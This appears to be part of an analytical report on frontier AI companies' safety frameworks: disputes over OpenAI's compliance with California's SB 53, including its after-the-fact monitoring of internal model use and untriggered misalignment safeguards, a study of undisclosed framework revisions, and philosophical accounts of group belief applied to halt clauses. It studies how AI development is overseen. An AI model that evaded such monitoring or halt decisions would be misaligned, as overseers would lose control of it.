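Whether OpenAI complied probably depends on which interpretation is used. The requirement never applied on OpenAI's own reading, but on the broader one the company had very likely fallen short. It monitored internal use of the model only by reviewing activity afterwards, and it acknowledged in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use.

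OpenAI's reading also depends on a judgement about autonomy, which it admits it has no robust test for. The system card contains evidence on both sides. US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that its own results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

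OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but for autonomy it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it might have had to apply the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

A court could settle what the clause means. SB 53 has no rule about ambiguous wording. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but a framework is not a contract. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Unless the office brings a case, OpenAI acts on its own interpretation.

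This makes uptake harder to measure. An engineer who had studied the public framework might have thought the release broke it, while colleagues who knew the "intended meaning" would have told her she had misunderstood. If SB 53 covered her job, it would probably protect her for reporting her concern, since she would need only reasonable cause for her belief.

### What the wording permits

Clear wording does not help much if it lets executives do as they like. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, analysed which actions the framework demands, requests, encourages or allows. They compared its priorities with a list of 24 categories of AI risk and found that it requests evaluations in only a few categories and demands them in none.

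That last finding depends partly on how "demand" is defined. Coggins and colleagues use the word only for things people cannot work around, and they point out that the framework is just a PDF file. By that standard, almost no company policy demands anything. SB 53, which California enacted the same month as their analysis, also gives the framework legal force it lacked when OpenAI wrote it.

The findings about authority are more useful. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, appoints its members and provides the resources for the framework's tests. He can also decide without the group, because it "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

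If a law requires OpenAI to comply with its framework, acting on these permissions counts as compliance, just as performing the duties does. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended a safeguard and Altman rejected it, he would be using a power that the framework gives him. An employee could truthfully report that he had overruled the safety experts, and the attorney general might still find no violation.

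### Changes that companies did not announce

Staff and regulators also need to know when a framework changes. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European code requires a changelog. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much a reader could learn from such explanations.

Zhu collected the public frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected, for example, a commitment's scope, threshold or how strongly it bound the company. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

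Companies had published explanations for eight of the revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which the companies clearly announced 140. For another 134, they mentioned the commitment or its general type without saying what had changed or how. They did not identify the remaining 118. The share of undisclosed changes is 64% if partial announcements count as undisclosed, and 30% if they don't.

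| Revision | Material changes | Not fully announced | Not identified at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, first version to second | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
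| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for them. For five other revisions, Anthropic has published marked-up copies that show every edit.

Some of the missing changes were important. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by the example of doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. It replaced this with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside research and government access. It made this commitment discretionary and did not include the change in its list.

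In Zhu's figures, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies also added 173 new commitments. Counting these as changes lowers the share to about 48%, so the figures do not show that the documents became weaker overall. Companies failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

Zhu thinks decoupling explains this better than structural secrecy, which doesn't explain why bad news would go missing more often than good news. But Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write a changelog may be proudest of what they added.

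The exact percentages are uncertain. Zhu was the only human coder. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, although Anthropic's frameworks were among those studied. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments and agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed much less on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of these disagreements were about partial announcements. On this sample, the two models put the share not fully announced at 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

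The result also depends on how changes are counted. Companies often describe changes by theme, so splitting one commitment into three can add three unannounced changes to the count. When Zhu counted by section of the document, the share not fully announced fell from 64% to 49%.

SB 53 has not obviously improved disclosure. The disclosed share was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law made a difference. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction. This would take little work, since companies already have both versions, and it would give staff a reliable way to update what they know.

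### Paperwork and vaguer promises

Some sociologists would expect laws like these to produce more documents without making anyone safer. The best-known version of this argument comes from Lauren Edelman's work on American civil rights law, which banned discrimination at work from the 1960s without specifying what employers had to do. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Some of these helped employees, but others were mainly symbols of compliance. A 2011 study by Edelman and colleagues of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 found that judges increasingly treated the existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment.

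AI regulators could make the same mistake. In the Codex dispute, OpenAI defended itself partly by saying that the model had completed its "full testing and governance process". A regulator without its own experts might take a committee's approval as proof that the decision was sound.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), accounting professor Michael Power described a similar problem with audits. Auditors often can't examine what matters, so they check the organisation's systems for controlling it. Staff then spend time making their work easy to audit. Kroll and colleagues similarly criticise AI developers for auditing and documenting models without considering how this makes anyone safer.

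A duty to comply can also discourage companies from making clear promises. A company is more likely to be penalized for continuing past a precise threshold at which it promised to stop than for breaking a promise to "take appropriate measures." SB 53 requires a company to describe its thresholds but sets no minimum precision. But companies were already softening their language without this pressure. xAI replaced firm commitments with "may" in August 2025, before California had passed the law.

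The best reply to these objections is that legal duties can change behaviour when someone checks compliance. California's workplace safety agency inspects some firms at random. This allowed David Levine and colleagues to compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. They reported in 2012 that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. In a 2010 study of American environmental rules, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that companies were more likely to keep promises to regulate themselves when regulators watched them closely.

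Inspections may do less for AI safety than for workplace safety, because an inspector can see whether a saw has a guard far more easily than whether an AI company's tests would detect a dangerous model. But an inspector with the right records could see many of the failures at AI companies, such as a test that staff finished after the launch or a warning that nobody answered. Companies that sign the European code commit to recording key decisions about serious risks and giving those records to the EU's AI Office on request. SB 53 gives California no equivalent power to inspect companies routinely, so the state will usually need an employee to tell it where to look.

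## Does a safety framework express what a company believes if its staff do not?

California can hold an AI company to its safety framework even if none of its staff believe in it. But people also ask whether a company believes what it publishes, or whether caution is part of its identity. Complete records of every launch might not settle these questions, because scholars disagree about what it means for a company to believe something. Organisation researchers have studied organisational identity, which is roughly what an organisation is and stands for, while philosophers have asked when it is correct to say that a group believes something.

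### What a company claims and what its members share

Stuart Albert and David Whetten developed the idea of organisational identity after a discussion of a small cut to one programme at their school became an emotional argument about what the school essentially was (Ravasi and Canato, 2013, *How do I know who you think you are*). In 1985 Albert and Whetten defined an organisation's identity as the features that its members see as central, enduring and distinctive.

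Researchers have disagreed about where to look for an organisation's identity. Some, including Whetten and Alison Mackey in 2002, looked at the official claims an organisation makes about itself, while others looked at what its members believe about it. Ravasi and Phillips (2011), in *Strategies of Alignment*, call these identity claims and identity beliefs. Leaders make official claims partly to win outside support and partly to influence how staff see the organisation. A company that publishes a halt clause is both making a promise and claiming to be the kind of company that would stop.

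If identity consists of official claims, a framework expresses it almost by definition. But Whetten does not count every slogan, and advises researchers to look for "irreversible commitments", such as investments or policies that bind people to act as the organisation says it does. By this standard, a halt clause is weak evidence of identity if the company can rewrite it at any time, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. The classifiers Anthropic built under the same policy are better evidence because they were costly to build and run.

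If a company's identity consists of shared beliefs, a published framework expresses that identity only if staff recognise their company in it. Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000) argued in *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability* that identity is less enduring than Albert and Whetten had supposed, because an organisation's identity and its outside image keep influencing each other. A survey of staff beliefs might therefore go out of date quickly, especially at a company growing as fast as Anthropic.

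Davide Ravasi and Majken Schultz combined the two views in *Responding to Organizational Identity Threats* (2006), treating official claims and shared understandings as parts of identity that change together. They studied Bang & Olufsen, a Danish maker of expensive audio and video equipment. Under pressure from larger competitors, its managers wrote down what made the company distinctive, in terms such as "Essentiality" and "Domesticity". The managers based these terms on how the company already designed its products (Ravasi, *Organizational Identity, Culture, and Image*, 2016), so staff could recognise them as a description of their own work. An AI company that writes a rule for a danger it has never faced has no such practice to describe, so its staff have less reason to recognise their own work in the rule.

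Seniority also affects how people see their organisation. Ravasi cites research in which lower-level employees tended to base their view on the organisation's culture, while top managers based theirs on its strategy. An executive thinking of next year's safety plan and an engineer thinking of last month's launch could sincerely disagree about whether their company is cautious.

### What published texts can show

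Researchers can study a company's public claims without its cooperation. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024 about the future of AI, one by Sam Altman of OpenAI and a much longer one by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Barkett found the same rhetoric in both. Each man denied being a prophet but made prophecies, presented very powerful AI as the next step in human history, and admitted risks without changing his optimistic conclusion. Each also made his company seem indispensable while hardly mentioning it.

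Barkett acknowledges that this method can't show how readers respond to a text. An Anthropic employee might have found Amodei's essay inspiring or embarrassing, or not finished it. The essays are also personal statements, not safety frameworks.

Wilfley and colleagues covered far more text, but they too studied only what a company chose to publish. Of the 424 OpenAI web articles they collected, only 16 contained the word "ethics" or a variant of it. The article with the most uses was about a new compliance officer, and every use was in the title of his previous job at Uber. This is good evidence of the vocabulary OpenAI preferred in public, but its staff may still talk about ethics constantly among themselves.

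Ravasi and Canato warn that organisations may describe themselves differently to outsiders than to their own members. Internal documents would therefore help, but they would still be an imperfect guide to belief, because people also try to make a good impression on colleagues and interviewers. Studies like these examine identity itself if identity consists of official claims, but if it consists of shared beliefs, they examine only what leaders would like people to believe.

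### When a group believes something

Most philosophers who write about group belief think that a group can believe something even if none of its members does. They disagree about what the members have to do instead. A minority think that what a group believes depends on what its members believe.

On the simplest account, a group believes something if a substantial majority of its members do. People often talk this way when they summarise opinion. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), a philosophical essay, gives the example of Russia in 1916 believing that Rasputin was dishonest.

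On Margaret Gilbert's joint acceptance account, a group believes something when its members have each openly expressed their willingness to accept it together, and all of them know this. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey rejects the account but explains its appeal with an example in *Group belief* (Oxford University Press). A philosophy department agrees that Jane Smith is the best applicant to its graduate programme. None of its members believes this, but they all think the university's administrators are most likely to approve her. The department then defends her to the administrators and works hard to recruit her. The natural explanation of this behaviour is that it believes she is the best applicant.

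Raimo Tuomela's version requires joint acceptance only from the members with authority to settle the group's view, whom philosophers call operative members. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, gives the example of Apple, whose shop workers belong to the company but have no say in what it believes.

On Philip Pettit's account, a group can hold a belief that none of its members hold. If the operative members all know that a claim is true only when several smaller claims are true, the group believes the claim when a majority of them believe each smaller one. For example, three directors of a tobacco company might all think smoking is dangerous, but one thinks it causes only emphysema, another only lung cancer and the third only heart disease. For each disease, two of the three think smoking doesn't cause it, so on Pettit's account the company believes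 that smoking is safe.

Lackey's own account of group belief requires that a significant percentage of the operative members believe the claim, and that their combined reasons not seriously contradict one another. On her view, whether the group's belief is justified also depends on what evidence the members have and what evidence they should have had, as Brown explains in *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence*. Executives who sincerely believed their company would halt a dangerous test, but had never checked whether anyone could stop it, might well fail this standard.

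A different approach is to attribute to a group whatever belief best explains its conduct. A university might pay women less and promote them less often, even though few people there believe women's work is worth less. Its rules and habits produce the same behaviour as that belief would, so it can make sense to say the university holds it.

### Can a company lie about what it believes?

Lackey's main argument against joint acceptance is about lying. In her example, a slightly fictionalised version of real events, the directors of the tobacco company Philip Morris all believe the evidence that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position will be that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful. The company prints this in its advertising and defends it against critics.

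To lie is to state something you believe to be false in order to deceive, and Philip Morris seems to be doing that. But its directors have jointly accepted the official position, so on the joint acceptance account the company believes it and is not lying when it states it. On that account, any board could avoid lying by first voting to accept what it planned to say. A reviewer of Lackey's book *The Epistemology of Groups* found this objection to the account compelling.

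Schwengerer replies that the company in this case really isn't lying, but that it deserves blame for forming its belief improperly. If the company as a group has the scientific evidence, it has failed to fit its belief to it. If the directors have also refused to accept the evidence on the company's behalf, its beliefs are consistent, but it lacks evidence it should have. Schwengerer compares it to a physicist who protects a favourite theory by avoiding every talk and article that might refute it.

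With this reply, defenders of joint acceptance can still blame the company, but they seem to blame it for the wrong thing. The physicist may be fooling himself, whereas the directors know the truth and adopted the official position to mislead customers. Schwengerer's second reading also makes it too easy for a company to be ignorant. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Do Groups Know* describes a variant in which everyone at the company knows the evidence and thinks it is a reason to put warnings on cigarette boxes, but because of the cost, none of them would agree to accept this as a group. If a company has only the evidence that its board has formally accepted, the board can keep it ignorant by leaving what every director knows out of the minutes.

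Suppose the leaders of an AI company publish a halt clause but privately expect never to use it. On the joint acceptance account, the company believes it would stop and is mistaken. On Lackey's account, the company has lied about what it would do, which is the better description. But neither verdict depends on whether the rest of the staff believe in the halt clause or have even heard of it.

### One company, eight answers

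Suppose an AI company has 1,000 staff. Its 20 decision-makers openly and unanimously adopted a framework saying that the company will hold back any model that crosses a threshold until its safeguards are good enough. Fifteen of them believe the company would do so. The other five voted for the framework because governments expected one. Of the other 980 staff, only 200 have read it. Does the company believe it would hold back a dangerous model?

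If only people who have read the framework can believe this, at most 215 of the 1,000 do, far from a majority. But "the company" might mean only its leaders, 75% of whom believe it. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* notes that people use group names in both ways. For example, someone who says Russia was surprised by Germany's demands in the 1917–18 peace talks probably means the Russian government. The answer could also change if some of the 780 believe the company would stop because of its reputation, since they could believe that without reading the framework.

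On Gilbert's account, the staff as a whole do not believe what the framework says, because most of them have not read it and never agreed to accept it. The 20 decision-makers did agree, so they believe it as a group, even though five of them privately doubt it. On Tuomela's account, their agreement is enough for the whole company to believe it.

Pettit's account also implies that the company believes it will hold back a dangerous model. The company will do so only if the tests detect the danger, the results reach the chief executive and she acts on them. Fifteen of the 20 decision-makers believe the whole claim, so at least 15 believe each part. But suppose instead that seven doubted the tests, seven others doubted that the results would reach her and the remaining six doubted that she would act. None of the 20 would then believe that the company would hold back the model. Yet 13 or 14 of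 them would believe each part, so on Pettit's account the company would believe the whole claim. That is a bad way to judge a halt clause, because the clause fails if any one part fails.

Lackey would probably accept 15 out of 20 as a significant percentage, though she gives no number. She would also consider their reasons for the belief. If eight think the chief executive would insist on stopping regardless of what the law required, and seven think she would stop only because the law forced her to, their reasons contradict each other, so on Lackey's account the company might have no belief on the matter.

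This condition seems too strict. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* describes a tobacco board whose 11 members all believe that smoking causes cancer. Six blame one chemical, five blame another, and each camp denies the other's explanation. If the board announces that smoking is safe, it is surely lying, but on Lackey's account it isn't, because it doesn't believe that smoking causes cancer. Similarly, if all 15 decision-makers expect the company to stop, their disagreement about the chief executive's motives seems an odd reason to deny that the company expects to stop.

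The numbers alone aren't enough to show what best explains the company's conduct. The belief helps explain it if the company leaves time for delays and keeps an older model ready to release instead, but the opposite belief fits better if the company promises customers delivery dates it couldn't meet after any delay.

Researchers who study official claims would say that caution is part of the company's identity, at least if the framework commits the company to anything, while those who study shared beliefs would be less sure. Ravasi and Canato reviewed 33 studies of organisational identity and found no accepted rule for how many members must agree. The answer is clear only in extreme cases, such as 90% or 10% agreement, and 21.5% is closer to the low extreme.

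Whether a framework expresses what a company believes depends largely on whose beliefs count. At a second company, the 20 decision-makers adopted the same framework although none of them believes in it, while all 980 other staff do.

| What has to be true | 15 of 20 decision-makers believe it, and 200 other staff have read it | No decision-maker believes it, but all 980 other staff do |
|---|---|---|
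| Most staff believe it | No | Yes |
| All staff jointly accept it (Gilbert) | No | Only if staff have openly agreed to it |
| Decision-makers jointly accept it (Tuomela) | Yes | Yes |
| Most decision-makers believe each part (Pettit) | Yes | Depends on which parts they doubt |
| Enough decision-makers believe it for compatible reasons (Lackey) | Yes, if their reasons are compatible | No |
| It best explains the company's conduct | Depends on the conduct | Depends on the conduct |
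| It is among the company's binding official claims | Yes, if it binds | Yes, if it binds |
| It is a shared belief about the company | Probably not | Yes |

The second company would be the more dangerous of the two, because none of the people who could stop a launch expects to do so. It would still do very well in a staff survey, since 98% of its employees believe in the framework.

*Believing is said of groups in many ways* defends pluralism, the view that there are several legitimate kinds of group belief and that the right one depends on why we are asking. For instance, if most of the board disbelieved what the company said, a fine makes sense because it hurts shareholders, who then put pressure on the board. If the company's procedures caused the trouble, an order to change them would make more sense. The two AI companies also need different remedies. The first needs to tell more of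 its staff about the framework, while the second needs different leaders.

### Is uptake necessary?

Part of the disagreement about whether frameworks need staff uptake goes away if we separate a company's commitments from its beliefs and its self-understanding. A commitment binds the company to do something, and people with the authority to make one can do so whatever they privately think, just as a borrower who never means to repay still owes the money. A company's belief that it would stop is a view about what will happen. Its self-understanding is broader and includes what its people regard as in or out of character for it. Ravasi and Phillips note that members tend to resist plans that conflict with their idea of the organisation, because such plans seem inappropriate. If a manager proposed skipping a safety test and colleagues replied "we don't do that here", that would suggest testing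 had become part of the company's self-understanding.

A company can therefore be committed to a safety framework that its staff do not use. The best argument that belief and self-understanding do require staff to use the framework is that an unused one cannot explain what the company does. Even in the standard example of joint acceptance, we say that a philosophy department believes Jane Smith is the best applicant partly because it goes on to recruit her. If it had voted for her and then offered the place to someone else, the vote would look like a formality.

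This test applies to a halt clause even before a model crosses a threshold, because a company that expects to stop has preparations to make, such as deciding who can pause a model's testing and making sure the controls work. A company can be sincere without ever having had to stop, just as a person can sincerely believe he would rescue a drowning child without ever having met one. But if it has made none of these preparations, the halt clause explains nothing about how it behaves, except perhaps in its dealings with governments and the press.

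The argument against requiring staff to believe a framework is that official words can matter before anyone believes them. A law such as California's can make them binding. They also give dissenters something to cite. If an employee says "I think this launch is too risky", her manager can outweigh her opinion with his own, but if she can say "we promised not to do this", he has to explain why the promise doesn't apply. She doesn't need to convince him that the framework is wise, or be sure of it herself.

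A company's statements can also change its practice later. In 2013 Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defended "aspirational talk", in which a company describes ideals of social responsibility that it does not yet meet. They argued that such talk can push the company to improve by raising expectations inside and outside it. If critics punish every gap between words and actions, companies may promise only what they already do.

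There is some evidence that a company's official words can change how its staff work. In 2012 Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for banks that finance large projects such as dams. They argued that banks that had adopted the standard mostly for show could become trapped by their own words and gradually commit to it, which is a form of recoupling. Ravasi describes a similar effect at Alessi, an Italian kitchenware maker. Its leaders said it should act like a publisher in its dealings with famous designers, and the comparison helped them change how people worked. But when the chief executive of Carlsberg, the Danish brewer, wanted it to be more like a company selling fast-moving consumer goods, some staff resisted because they thought this betrayed its tradition of craftsmanship. New official words probably work better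 when they build on something staff are already proud of.

Talk can also take the place of action. The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that an organisation facing conflicting demands may satisfy some people with words and others with actions. A framework could reassure governments enough that they stop asking for anything stronger, leaving the company under less pressure to change than if it had published nothing. To distinguish this from aspiration, we would need to see whether the gap between the framework and practice closes over time, and whether the company keeps its promise once doing so becomes expensive.

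Aspirational talk works only when someone cites the promise and someone else feels bound by it. The argument therefore shows that people can take up a framework after it is published, not that a company can do without their uptake. A framework that nobody has taken up yet can express what a company is committed to and what its leaders would like it to become, but it is too early to say that it expresses what the company understands itself to be.

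### Whose uptake, and how much

Knowing the text is probably the least important part of how staff take up a framework. If the drafters listened carefully to their colleagues and wrote down what those colleagues already thought about danger, the framework could express the company's self-understanding even if most staff never opened it. Anthropic's staff, for example, were worried about AI before the company had a policy for them to read. Procedures are different from attitudes, though, because even a cautious person can't follow a reporting deadline without knowing what it is.

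It also matters which staff believe in a framework. Most of the invented company's 1,000 employees will never affect whether it holds back a model. Perhaps 50 will, including the evaluators, the staff who answer alerts, their managers and the executives. If the 200 staff who have read the framework work mainly in sales and communications, the company is worse off than if only the 50 who affect the decision had read it.

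These 50 are not quite the philosophers' operative members. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* notes that this idea is too crude for organisations with layers of committees, where each committee must rely on the findings of the one below. It is too crude for an AI company as well. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a cybersecurity test. They were not deciding company policy, but the test went on.

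Executives also differ in power, so which of them believe the company would hold back a dangerous model can matter more than how many do. If 19 of the 20 decision-makers believe it, then on almost any account based on counting them, the company believes it too. But if the twentieth is a chief executive who can overrule the others, as OpenAI's framework allows, the company may well release the model.

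No single percentage of staff can therefore be enough for every company. A more useful measure may be how many people would have to leave before nobody insisted on the framework in a launch meeting. At xAI, losing one small safety team may have been enough. OpenAI is much larger, but when David Robinson resigned, it still lost someone who had helped draft its framework and could have told colleagues what a disputed clause was meant to prevent.
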